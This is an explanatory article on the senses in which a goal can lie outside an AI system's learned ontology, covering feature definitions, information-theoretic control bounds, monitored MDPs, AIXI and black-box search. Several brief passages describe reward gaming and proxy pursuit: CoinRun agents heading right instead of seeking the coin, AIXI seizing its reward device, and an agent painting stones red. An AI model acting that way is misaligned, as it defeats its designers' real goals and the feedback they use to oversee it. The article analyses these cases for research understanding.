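# Senses in which a goal can lie outside an AI system's learned ontology

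## What does it mean for a goal to lie outside a system's learned ontology?

A learned ontology is the set of distinctions, objects and properties that a trained AI system's internal model uses to describe the world. It forms as training adjusts the system's parameters to predict inputs better or earn more reward, and nobody specifies it in advance. A goal lies outside the ontology when nothing in the ontology corresponds well to what the goal is about. This can happen in several ways. In some, the system can still reach the goal with extra computation, while in others no amount of computation will help.

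The word *ontology* comes from philosophy, where it means an account of what entities exist and what categories they fall into. Knowledge engineers, who build stores of facts for machines to reason over, gave it a technical sense. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) cites Gruber's 1993 definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", meaning a machine-readable list of classes, relations and constraints. A learned ontology is not explicitly specified anywhere. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) used the word for the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. He pointed out that a programmer can go through a hand-designed ontology and assign a value to each state, but may be unable to read one that the agent has learned from experience.

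A learned ontology also doesn't have to describe everything at one level. *Ontology identification problem*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, predicts that a realistic agent will think about wings when it does aerodynamics and atoms when it does chemistry.

### Features and referents

Researchers study a learned ontology through its features. Here, a feature is an internal quantity of the system that varies with some property of its input or of the world, but the field has not settled on one usage. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, directions in a network's activation space, nodes in a circuit, and entries in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the activations into many parts, each rarely active).

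*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires more than covariation: a feature must predict the presence of a concept, and intervening on the feature must change the behaviour connected with that concept. A network that registered the temperature of a room but never used it would have a temperature feature only in the looser sense, which requires covariation alone. The looser sense suits the present question because later training can lead a network to use a quantity it had previously ignored. The survey also allows for concepts that have no human name, so an ontology can be rich and still look empty to someone who searches it only for concepts people have named.

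The word "feature" is ambiguous in a second way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the neuron or direction inside the system, from its content, the condition outside the system that the vehicle represents. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

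A goal's referent is the thing or property in the world that the goal is about. Arbital's standard example is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns as much matter as it can into diamond. Its goal refers to carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, not to pictures of diamonds on its webcam. Some goals have no referent. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. That person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are, but ghosts don't exist. Wentworth's general point is that people value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than raw sense data, and that something inferred in one model may not correspond to anything in another model or in the world.

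### The goal a system holds and the goal that scores it

A system holds a goal when its choices keep steering toward that goal as conditions change. An evaluator, meaning anything outside the system's own concepts that scores its outputs, may apply a different goal. Training brings the two goals closer but does not make them identical. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the CoinRun experiment, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the course during training, and the agents learned to head right instead of seeking the coin.

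Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. An agent misgeneralises if it masters the training objective in those situations but, in new ones, competently pursues another goal and does very badly on the original. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes toy experiments on the same problem. Agents learn to pursue one target object, or two in succession, and the researchers try to predict from that history which object the agents will prefer in other environments.

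The distinction between being scored on a goal and holding one matters here because an evaluator has its own ontology. A laboratory with a mass spectrometer can score a system on isotopes even if the system has no concept of an isotope. To hold a goal about isotopes, the system must have something inside it that represents them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defends the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any kind of goal, but concedes that particular designs are restricted. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that tries out short programs as predictors of its sense data, can have goals only about functions of those data. Evaluators are limited too, and Friedl and colleagues stress that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on a variable they do not observe.

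### Three senses of "outside"

Suppose every state of the world either meets a goal or fails it. A system's ontology sorts these states into cells of states that it describes identically. Each cell has a share of states that meet the goal, weighted by how likely each state is. The pattern of these shares across cells distinguishes three cases: absence, wrong grain and composition.

A goal is absent from a system's ontology when even the system's fullest description of a state gives no information about what the goal refers to. This is a stricter condition than being unobserved. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for an agent that has no direct access to it when deciding, and their example is an AI that answers questions from weather reports. No instrument in the reports measures sunshine, but sunshine affects the instruments' readings, so the system can make a fair guess. Astronomers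 located Neptune in a similar way, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before Johann Galle observed it in 1846.

The grain is wrong when the share of states that meet the goal differs between cells but is neither zero nor one in some of them. The ontology may be too coarse, or it may be fine enough but divide states in different places, so that its cells straddle the goal's boundary. The system can favour the more promising cells but cannot choose within them. Some differences in grain are harmless. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which an inferred variable in one ontology is sure to have a translation in another; roughly, the variable has to account for what connects several observed parts of the world, and those parts have to carry it redundantly. The grain is also hard to establish in real networks. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers who use sparse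 autoencoders find more or fewer features, finer or coarser, depending on their settings, and have no principled basis for preferring one result. They doubt that a single true decomposition exists. So the best evidence that a model's grain is too coarse for a goal is a pair of states that differ in whether they meet the goal but produce the same internal activity, which is much stronger evidence than a gap in a list of extracted features.

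Composition is the case where every cell falls wholly inside or wholly outside the goal. The system's description of a state determines whether the state meets the goal, but no single feature does, and the rule that connects the features to the goal may be very long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical theorem that the shortest program that produces a given string in one universal programming language is longer than the shortest in another by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages. If a system could combine its features as freely as a programming language combines instructions, its rule would therefore be longer than the rule in a better-suited ontology by at most a bounded amount. That amount could still be large, and a network with a fixed number of layers does not combine its features that freely.

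### Hard limits and costs

A hard limit is a cap on goal attainment that no extra computation removes while the system's inputs and feedback stay fixed. Overhead is the extra description, computation, data or trials that a system needs to reach a level of attainment that is still reachable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates overhead with encryption, which leaves the amount of Shannon information in a text unchanged but makes that information far harder to use for someone who has only the encrypted text. Burning the text would instead create a hard limit, because no amount of computation could then recover it.

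Whether a goal lies outside a system's ontology depends on what is held fixed, so a claim that a system "cannot" pursue a goal means little until that is specified. A new sensor can change the answer. Friedl and colleagues, for example, represent Galle's telescope as a new input to the astronomer's decision, which made a latent variable observable. Even with the sensors fixed, better features can make a large difference. In another of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator receives everything the AI receives but cannot interpret the laser points, so the AI may judge the shape and distance of objects much better. A system that can keep learning can acquire such features with more data and training, but if its features are frozen, no computation on them can recover a distinction they have discarded. Feedback can also supply information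 about a referent that the system's sensors do not, provided the evaluator has access to it.

A shortage of computing time creates no hard limit in the sense defined above, but it can make a pattern impossible to find in practice. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Finzi and colleagues explain that the output of a strong generator is indistinguishable from chance to any observer who lacks the seed and whose running time grows only polynomially. (Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.) An observer with unlimited time could still find the pattern by trying every seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would need around 10^59 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

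Arbital's discussion of orthogonality gives an example of such a goal, which is to make a certain cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to do this, even for a huge payment. A system that faces a computational demand this large will perform no better than one that faces a hard limit. Unlike a hard limit, though, the amount of computation required can fall, sometimes abruptly, with a better algorithm.

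### Measuring attainment in bits

To compare the three cases one needs a common unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by preference. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved, divide by the total number, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

optimization in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

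*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates how to measure optimisation in bits with a system that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so the system has exerted log₂(4) = 2 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate it for most real problems, and that it presupposes a baseline for how likely each outcome would be without optimization. One commenter complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the measure gives them very different scores. The same reader thought that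 choosing the baseline was the whole problem, since a taco is a likely outcome in Berkeley but not in a desert.

These objections have force against bits as a general theory of intelligence. They matter much less in a small example where the baseline is a random draw from a known set and where effort goes into a separate account, as a cost. For that purpose a simpler quantity will do, the gain in bits:

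gain = log₂ (probability that the system meets the goal ÷ probability that a random choice meets it)

Suppose 8 out of 64 items meet a goal, so a random choice succeeds one time in eight. A system that always succeeds gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that succeeds half the time gains 2. A system that does no better than chance gains zero, which makes a total failure easy to recognise, and one that does worse has a negative gain. Averaging Yudkowsky's figure over outcomes, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does, would instead give a random chooser 3 bits one time in eight, or 0.375 bits on average. A hard limit caps the gain below what a fully informed chooser could reach.

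### A tray of 64 stones

Suppose an agent picks one stone from a tray of 64. The stones differ in colour, shape, surface, isotope and weight. The first four properties have two possible values each and weight has four, which makes 64 combinations, and the tray holds exactly one stone for each.

| Property | Values | What the agent senses | What the agent stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red, blue | red or blue | red or blue |
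| Shape | round, square | round or square | round or square |
| Surface | smooth, rough | smooth or rough | smooth or rough |
| Isotope | A, B | nothing | nothing |
| Weight | grades 1, 2, 3, 4 | the grade | light (1 or 2) or heavy (3 or 4) |

The stones lie in random order, so a stone's place on the tray carries no information. Every combination of properties occurs once, so a stone's other properties don't indicate its isotope either. Real isotopes differ slightly in mass, but on this tray the weight grade is independent of the isotope. The agent's ontology consists of four two-valued features, which give 16 possible descriptions. Each description fits four stones, which differ only in isotope and in weight grade within the light or the heavy class. Unless stated otherwise, the sensors and features stay fixed, the agent has unlimited computing time, and it gets no feedback from an evaluator.

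In the tray example, three goals illustrate the three cases. For absence, the goal is to pick a stone of isotope A. For wrong grain, it is to pick a stone of weight grade 3. For composition, it is to pick a stone that has an odd number of the four properties red, round, smooth and heavy, all of which the agent stores.

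## Can a system pursue a goal when nothing it senses or represents varies with it?

Suppose that, on the tray of 64 stones, isotope A is radioactive and isotope B is not. The agent senses colour, shape, surface and weight grade. Each of the 32 combinations of these readings fits exactly two stones, one radioactive and one not. Whatever rule the agent uses to choose from the readings, it picks a radioactive stone half the time, the same as if it picked at random. Its gain over a random pick is log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0 bits, while an agent with a Geiger counter could gain 1 bit. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, because the two stones in each pair give the agent identical data.

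Some ways of scoring agents hide this kind of failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models an agent with limited senses by allowing only policies that act alike in situations the agent cannot tell apart. Even the best of these policies may do worse than a fully informed one, so the paper measures regret, meaning lost return, against the best allowed policy. No allowed policy finds radioactive stones more often than the agent at the tray does, so the agent has zero regret by this measure even though it misses half the time.

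### Where the information is lost

A goal can go unrepresented because information about it never reaches the system, because the information reaches the sensors but no feature encodes it, or because a feature encodes it but the system doesn't use that feature to choose actions. If the system can still learn, only the first is impossible to overcome.

The system receives no information about radioactivity on the tray, so the gain stays at zero unless a new sensor or outside feedback changes what it receives.

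Now suppose the agent's camera registers whether a stone is smooth or rough, but the agent has learned no feature for surface texture. An attempt to pick smooth stones also gains 0 bits while the features stay frozen. Further learning can produce the missing feature, however, because the camera's output still contains the distinction.

Training an agent for reward may not teach it to represent the state on which its reward depends. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests agents on a task in which they steer a hidden automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, toward one of its accepting states. The agent sees every symbol that the automaton emits, and those symbols fully determine the automaton's state, but the network must still compute the state and remember it. The paper measures reward and the encoding of the state separately, because an agent can earn reward through a shortcut.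 How closely reward and encoding are linked depends on the strength of the optimizer, on how much the observations reveal, and on whether any symbol sends two different states to the same one. A stronger optimizer restored the link only partially. A learner could therefore in principle recover a distinction that it has not encoded, but it may never do so if it already earns its reward another way.

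The problem is easier to fix when a feature carries the information but the policy ignores it. An agent that stores colour but picks stones by shape needs a new rule for choosing, not a new sensor or feature. Something must still lead it to adopt that rule, such as an instruction or a score.

### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Control theory has a general result on how much a controller can do without information. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gives a second proof that is easier to follow.

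Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the internal state of the controller, which selects the action. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about X, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A controller with zero mutual information acts blindly (engineers call this open-loop control). The bound is:

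H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any one fixed action can achieve, starting from any probability distribution over states. The proof takes five steps:

1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller is in some particular state c. On those occasions it always takes the same action, so it does what a blind controller would do to a system with the starting distribution p(x|c).
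2. No blind action removes more than ΔH_blind from any distribution, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_blind.
3. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.
4. An observer who doesn't know C is at least as uncertain about the result as one who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.
5. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

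The second step is why the blind term has to range over every starting distribution. A sensor reading narrows down the possible states, and an action that achieves little on the original distribution may achieve a lot on the narrower one.

In Touchette and Lloyd's standard example, the system is a single bit, like a coin showing 0 or 1. The controller can leave the coin alone or turn it over. If the coin is equally likely to show 0 or 1, neither action changes that, so blind control removes no entropy. A controller that senses the coin's state can turn it over whenever it shows 1, so it always ends up showing 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy and uses 1 bit of information.

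To apply the bound to an unrepresented goal, let X be the property the goal is about. If nothing in the controller varies with X, the mutual information between the two is zero, so any reduction in the entropy of X must come from the blind term.

### What blind action can achieve

The blind term can be greater than zero. Touchette and Lloyd point out that an action that sends both 0 and 1 to 0 needs no information about where the coin started. People killed microbes by boiling their drinking water long before anyone had the concept of a microbe. If the tray had a switch that converted every stone of isotope B into isotope A, any stone the agent picked after pressing it would be radioactive, a gain of 1 bit over a random pick from the original tray.

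An agent that neither senses nor represents anything that varies with a goal may serve the goal, but it doesn't pursue it, because its choices would not adapt if conditions changed. If someone rewired the switch so that it turned A into B, the agent would have no reason to leave it alone. Since the agent's own concepts don't connect the right action to the goal, a designer, an inherited habit, an outside score, or luck has to do so.

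Blind action can also make things worse, because in some chaotic systems every available action magnifies small differences in the starting state. Touchette and Lloyd analyse the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave chaotically when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. If every available action multiplies uncertainty by an average factor of at least 2^λ per step, a blind controller's uncertainty grows by at least λ bits per step. When the smallest such factor is exactly 2^λ, a controller has to gather λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty constant.

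### Why lower entropy is not the same as success

A low-entropy outcome is predictable, but it may not be one that anyone wants. Touchette and Lloyd concede that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", though they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite.

Suppose the sensor in their coin example misreads the coin with probability *e*. The coin then ends up at 0 with probability 1 − *e* and at 1 with probability *e*. If *e* = 0, every coin ends up at 0, and if *e* = 1, every coin ends up at 1. Both controllers are optimal by the entropy standard because each removes a full bit of entropy using one bit of information, but the second always fails for someone who wants zeros.

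The bound can also be too weak to show that a goal needs information, because it limits how much entropy a controller can remove, not which outcome it can reach. If we add a third action that jams the coin at 1, a blind controller can remove a whole bit of entropy, so the bound no longer implies that removing a bit requires information. But always reaching 0 still takes a full bit of information, because the controller must leave the zeros alone and turn over the ones.

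The gain in bits can also differ from the mutual information. If the sensor is wrong one time in four and the coin starts out fair, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount. But the chance of ending at 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.58 bits. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis beyond entropy to more general convex cost functions.

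### Correlated stand-ins

An agent that cannot sense a property may still sense something that tends to accompany it. On a second tray, 24 of the 32 red stones and 8 of the 32 blue ones are radioactive, chosen at random within each colour. Half of the stones are radioactive, as before, but an agent that always picks a red stone now succeeds three times in four and gains about 0.58 bits. By the definition in the previous section, radioactivity is no longer strictly absent from this agent's ontology, because the colour feature gives some information about it.

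Research on information leakage, which asks how much an observer can learn about a secret, supplies a cap on what such a cue is worth. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines leakage as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between an observer's success with an observation and without it, which has the same form as the gain in bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) contains a proof that, for any hidden property that affects the reading only through the state x, this quantity is at most

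log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

where y is the sensor's reading. The formula takes each possible reading in turn, finds the state that makes it most likely, and adds up those probabilities. On the second tray, a radioactive stone is red with probability 0.75 and a non-radioactive one is blue with probability 0.75. The sum is 1.5 and the cap is log₂ 1.5, exactly what the agent gains by picking red. When the reading is independent of the state, the probabilities add up to 1 and the cap is zero.

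This cap applies to guesses about one stone at a time, and an agent that can search a whole tray for a rare cue may exceed it. Suppose that one radioactive stone on the first tray had a yellow spot and no other stone did. For a stone drawn at random, the cap would be only about 0.04 bits, because the stone would almost never have the spot. But an agent that looked for the spot would succeed every time and gain the full bit.

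A stand-in helps only if the agent uses it in the right direction. On the second tray, an agent that favours blue stones succeeds only one time in four, for a gain of −1 bit. An agent with a colour feature but no information about radioactivity has no reason to favour red over blue, and if it picks which colour to favour by tossing a coin, its expected success rate is again one half. Information about which colour to favour has to come from outside the agent, for example from a designer who knows about the correlation or from a score.

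The benefit also lasts only as long as the correlation does. If the next delivery of stones reverses the proportions, the agent that learned to pick red does slightly worse than chance. The CoinRun agents that headed right instead of seeking the coin had also adopted a stand-in for the goal. The correlation can also break when an agent gains more control over the stand-in. If the red-seeking agent has a paintbrush, it can pick any stone and paint it red. It then always gets red stones, but its gain on radioactivity falls to zero.

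### Goals that only the designer can observe

A goal may be well defined even if the agent cannot observe it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines Richard Sutton's hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward that the agent receives. The paper calls a goal subjective when the agent could compute the reward from its own observations, and objective when a designer with a separate stream of observations supplies the reward. The designer may observe more than the agent does.

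"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" proves a theorem that gives the conditions under which a reward can express a goal. A goal here is a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories. The ranking fits some reward function, together with a rule for discounting later rewards, if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. The fifth requires that putting the same event in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. The theorem also applies to objective goals if the ranking covers the designer's histories instead of the agent's.

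A designer with a Geiger counter can therefore set the goal of picking radioactive stones for an agent that lacks one. But the theorem is about expressing a goal and doesn't guarantee that the agent can attain it. The agent still has to choose using the information it receives. If it never receives the rewards, even a flawless reward function leaves its gain on the first tray at zero. If it does receive them, they are a new input, and learning from them is a separate question.

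### Rewards that the agent cannot observe

Researchers model the intermediate situation, in which the reward exists but reaches the agent only sometimes or never, as a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP). A Mon-MDP takes an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, and adds a monitor that either passes on or withholds the true reward at each step. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The task stays the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if still present.

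Temporary access to a reward may be enough for a system to keep pursuing it. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, which makes rewards visible but carries a penalty for as long as it is on. The agent has to press the button at first to find out where the reward is. After that, the best policy is to leave the monitoring off and use what it has learned to collect a reward it no longer sees.

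If even one reward is never observable, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent will find the best policy, and researchers call the problem unsolvable. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never observe, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. However often it goes left, it cannot find out which. They propose that the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never see, and their algorithm provably approaches the best policy under that assumption.

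In a test on a small grid, some squares carried a reward of −10 that the monitor always withheld. The algorithm learned to avoid those squares, whereas the leading earlier method kept visiting them because it never revised its random initial estimates. The algorithm assumes the worst about rewards it cannot observe, and in this test the hidden rewards were as bad as the rules allowed. If the squares had carried a high reward instead, it would still have avoided them. It therefore guarantees worst-case performance but may not achieve the hidden goal.

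The same paper shows that learning slows when the monitor rarely reveals a reward, but more experience stops helping only when the probability of revealing it is exactly zero. Let ρ be the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor reveals a reward. The paper's bound on the number of steps at which the algorithm performs noticeably worse than it should grows in proportion to 1/ρ. Compared with ρ = 1, the bound is 20 times larger when ρ is 1/20 and 1,000 times larger when ρ is 1/1,000. The paper also proves, in a simpler setting, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence. In the experiments, the algorithm learned much more slowly when rewards were visible 5% of the time, but it still reached the right policy.

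*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) describes agents that learned near-optimal policies even though their environments formally count as unsolvable. The formal definition lets the reward in each unobserved state take any value, while a neural network extrapolates from similar states. In one experiment, a simulated robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, gaining 1 point for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. In one version, it sees these rewards only if it asks for monitoring, and it loses 0.2 points each time it asks. A robot that trained a network to predict the rewards soon stopped asking, while one that treated missing rewards as zero kept asking at every step.

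The robot infers rewards it can't observe by assuming that similar states have similar rewards, and it makes mistakes when that assumption is false. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization and report that it led to undesirable behaviour. To address it, they train several reward models and choose actions that do well according to the most pessimistic of them. They call the problem hopeless when no reward is ever observable, because every policy is then optimal for some reward function that fits the agent's experience.

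The theory of partial monitoring distinguishes slow learning from no learning more exactly, for repeated games with a finite number of actions. After each action, the learner sees a feedback symbol instead of the action's loss. It only needs to work out how losses differ between actions, not the losses themselves. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) explains that a game is globally observable if, for every pair of actions, some function of the feedback from all the actions gives the difference between the pair's losses, whatever the outcome.

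*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes the classification of these games by regret, the learner's extra loss compared with the best single action. Regret is zero in trivial games. In the others, it grows over n rounds roughly as √n or n^(2/3) if the game is globally observable, and in proportion to n if it is not. After a million rounds, leaving constants aside, the average regret per round is about 0.001 in the √n games and 0.01 in the n^(2/3) games, while in the remaining games it does not shrink. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) derives the same four classes for a more general family of games and explains that regret in the last class grows in proportion to n because the feedback cannot distinguish between at least two actions that could each be best.

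### AIXI and goals about sense data

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has a different sort of restriction. It is too powerful for any real computer to run, but like AIXI-tl, it can have goals only about what it perceives. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) sets out the standard formalism, in which the agent takes an action at each step and receives a percept made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its percepts so far. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how it then chooses actions that maximise the total reward it expects across the futures those programs predict.

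Some of these programs may contain a great deal of information about the world. For example, a program could hold information about diamonds because it predicts a webcam's images by simulating the carbon atoms in front of the lens. But AIXI ranks futures by reward alone, so when it evaluates outcomes, it uses this information only to forecast reward. Two futures with the same rewards are equally good for AIXI even if only one contains diamonds. A designer could reward AIXI for every diamond it makes, but the reward would only be a proxy for diamonds, and AIXI would seize the reward device if it predicted more reward that way. Further learning would not change this, because the ranking by reward is part of AIXI's definition.

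Goals about sense data can be broader than this. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats AIXI as one member of a family of agents that assign a utility to the whole history of their actions and observations. That utility could be the number of diamonds that probably exist, given the history. An agent that maximised this estimate would try to make real diamonds. Replacing the webcam's feed with a recording would not raise the estimate, because the history would include that action. The paper proposes utility functions of this broad type, which depend on the model of the environment that the agent infers. Such an agent still could not choose between worlds that produce the same history, and someone would have to identify what represents diamonds in a model that no person had designed.

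## Can a system optimize for something it has no concept of if it is given a score?

An agent that neither senses nor represents radioactivity gains 0 bits from a single pick from the tray of 64 stones. Now suppose a technician tests each stone the agent picks with a Geiger counter and reports 1 if it is radioactive and 0 if it is not. The agent sets aside every stone that scores 0 and stops at the first that scores 1. It always ends up with a radioactive stone, a gain of 1 bit over a single random pick, although it still has no feature that varies with radioactivity. The agent can use the score in place of the missing concept, but it may need more than one pick.

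### Black-box search

Computer scientists call this black-box search, because the algorithm has access to the scores but not to how they are computed. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, define a black-box search algorithm as a rule that chooses a new candidate based on the candidates tried so far and their scores. Evolutionary algorithms do this in a loop, without needing to represent what the score measures. They propose some candidates, get a score for each, keep the best, and vary those to produce the next candidates.

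Suppose the agent picks from 64 stones in random order, never picking the same one twice, and *n* of the stones are acceptable. In that order, the acceptable stones divide the others into *n* + 1 stretches with the same average length, so the agent picks (64 − *n*)/(*n* + 1) unacceptable stones on average before it reaches an acceptable one. Counting the acceptable one gives 65/(*n* + 1) picks, which agrees with the general formula that Igel and Toussaint quote. With 32 radioactive stones, the average is 65/33, or about 1.97 picks. If only one particular stone is acceptable, the average is 65/2, or 32.5.

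Finding one stone in 64 is a gain of 6 bits. More generally, if a share 2^−k of all candidates meets the goal, a single random pick succeeds with probability 2^−k, and *m* blind trials succeed with at most *m* times that probability. So *m* trials gain at most log₂ *m* bits, and gaining *k* bits takes on the order of 2^k trials. A computer that tests a billion candidates per second needs about a second for 2^30 trials, 37 years for 2^60, and 38 million years for 2^80. Blind search has no hard limit on the bits it can gain, but it soon takes too long to be practical.

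The score also helps only while the agent keeps receiving it. If the technician goes home, the agent is back to 0 bits on the next tray, because it has no feature to attach what it learned to. If the technician had been scoring stones for redness, a few picks would have been enough for the agent to connect the score with its colour feature and continue without help.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

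Search can take far fewer than 2^k trials when the searcher's guesses suit the problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no algorithm's guesses suit problems in general. If performance depends only on the scores of the distinct candidates tried, every search algorithm has the same average performance over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. An algorithm that climbs toward higher scores does no better on average than one that descends toward lower ones or one that chooses at random, because when all assignments are equally likely, the scores seen so far carry no information about the scores still to come.

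The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that search is hopeless, because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to face. They add that structure in a problem is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another unless someone knows that structure and builds it into the algorithm.

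Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. All algorithms perform equally well on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. If the 32 radioactive stones could be any 32 of the 64, with every arrangement equally likely, the set would be closed and no strategy could average fewer than 1.97 picks.

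Each of the agent's 16 descriptions fits four stones on the tray, two of which are radioactive. If the first pick scores 0, two of its three lookalikes are radioactive, and if the second pick also scores 0, both of the remaining ones are. An agent that sticks to lookalikes therefore needs 1 + 1/2 + 1/6, or about 1.67, picks on average to find a radioactive stone. One that avoids lookalikes for as long as it can needs about 2. To use the better strategy, the agent needs to know that half of each group of lookalikes will score, which it could have learned from scores on earlier trays without having a concept of radioactivity.

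A score that gives partial credit can shorten a search even more. If a lock with 20 switches opens at only one setting, and the only feedback is whether it has opened, finding that setting takes about 524,000 trials on average. If a display shows how many switches are right, someone who flips one switch at a time needs at most 21 trials. But this works only if the searcher can directly vary what the display counts. If a scrambler matches each setting of the searcher's switches to a random setting of the lock's, the average returns to about 524,000, even though the display still works.

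A system's ontology affects how easily it can search, because the system makes new candidates by changing the features in which it describes the old ones. Search is easier when candidates that are close together in those features also have similar scores. Igel and Toussaint prove that a set of problems is not closed under permutation if there is a limit, below the maximum possible, on how steeply scores change between neighbouring candidates or on how many local optima there are. Their example of a function that breaks the limit on local optima is parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Changing any one item in the count reverses the answer, so a near miss scores no better than any other failure.

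### Program search with language models

The most successful recent searches of this kind use a language model to propose candidates. In *MILP-Evo* (2026), which applies the method to software for solving optimization problems, the model explores a space of programs and an evaluator supplies the selection pressure.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system of this type. It found new constructions in mathematics by evolving single Python functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (May 2025), evolves whole files with hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model.

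In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system keeps a population of programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each version and gives it a numerical score. The best new programs go into later rounds.

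Suppose the task is to find a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. AlphaEvolve alters programs rather than adding and removing edges directly, as a traditional search would. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this favours simple, structured solutions, because elegant objects often have short descriptions as code and many mediocre ones don't. In Wolpert and Macready's terms, the proposals are aligned with the problems that mathematicians tend to pose. The evolved programs are usually themselves search methods. Each has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, so a single call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

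Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, reports that it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 30% reduction in errors when detecting genetic variants. On a problem in managing electricity grids, the system helped a neural network find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.

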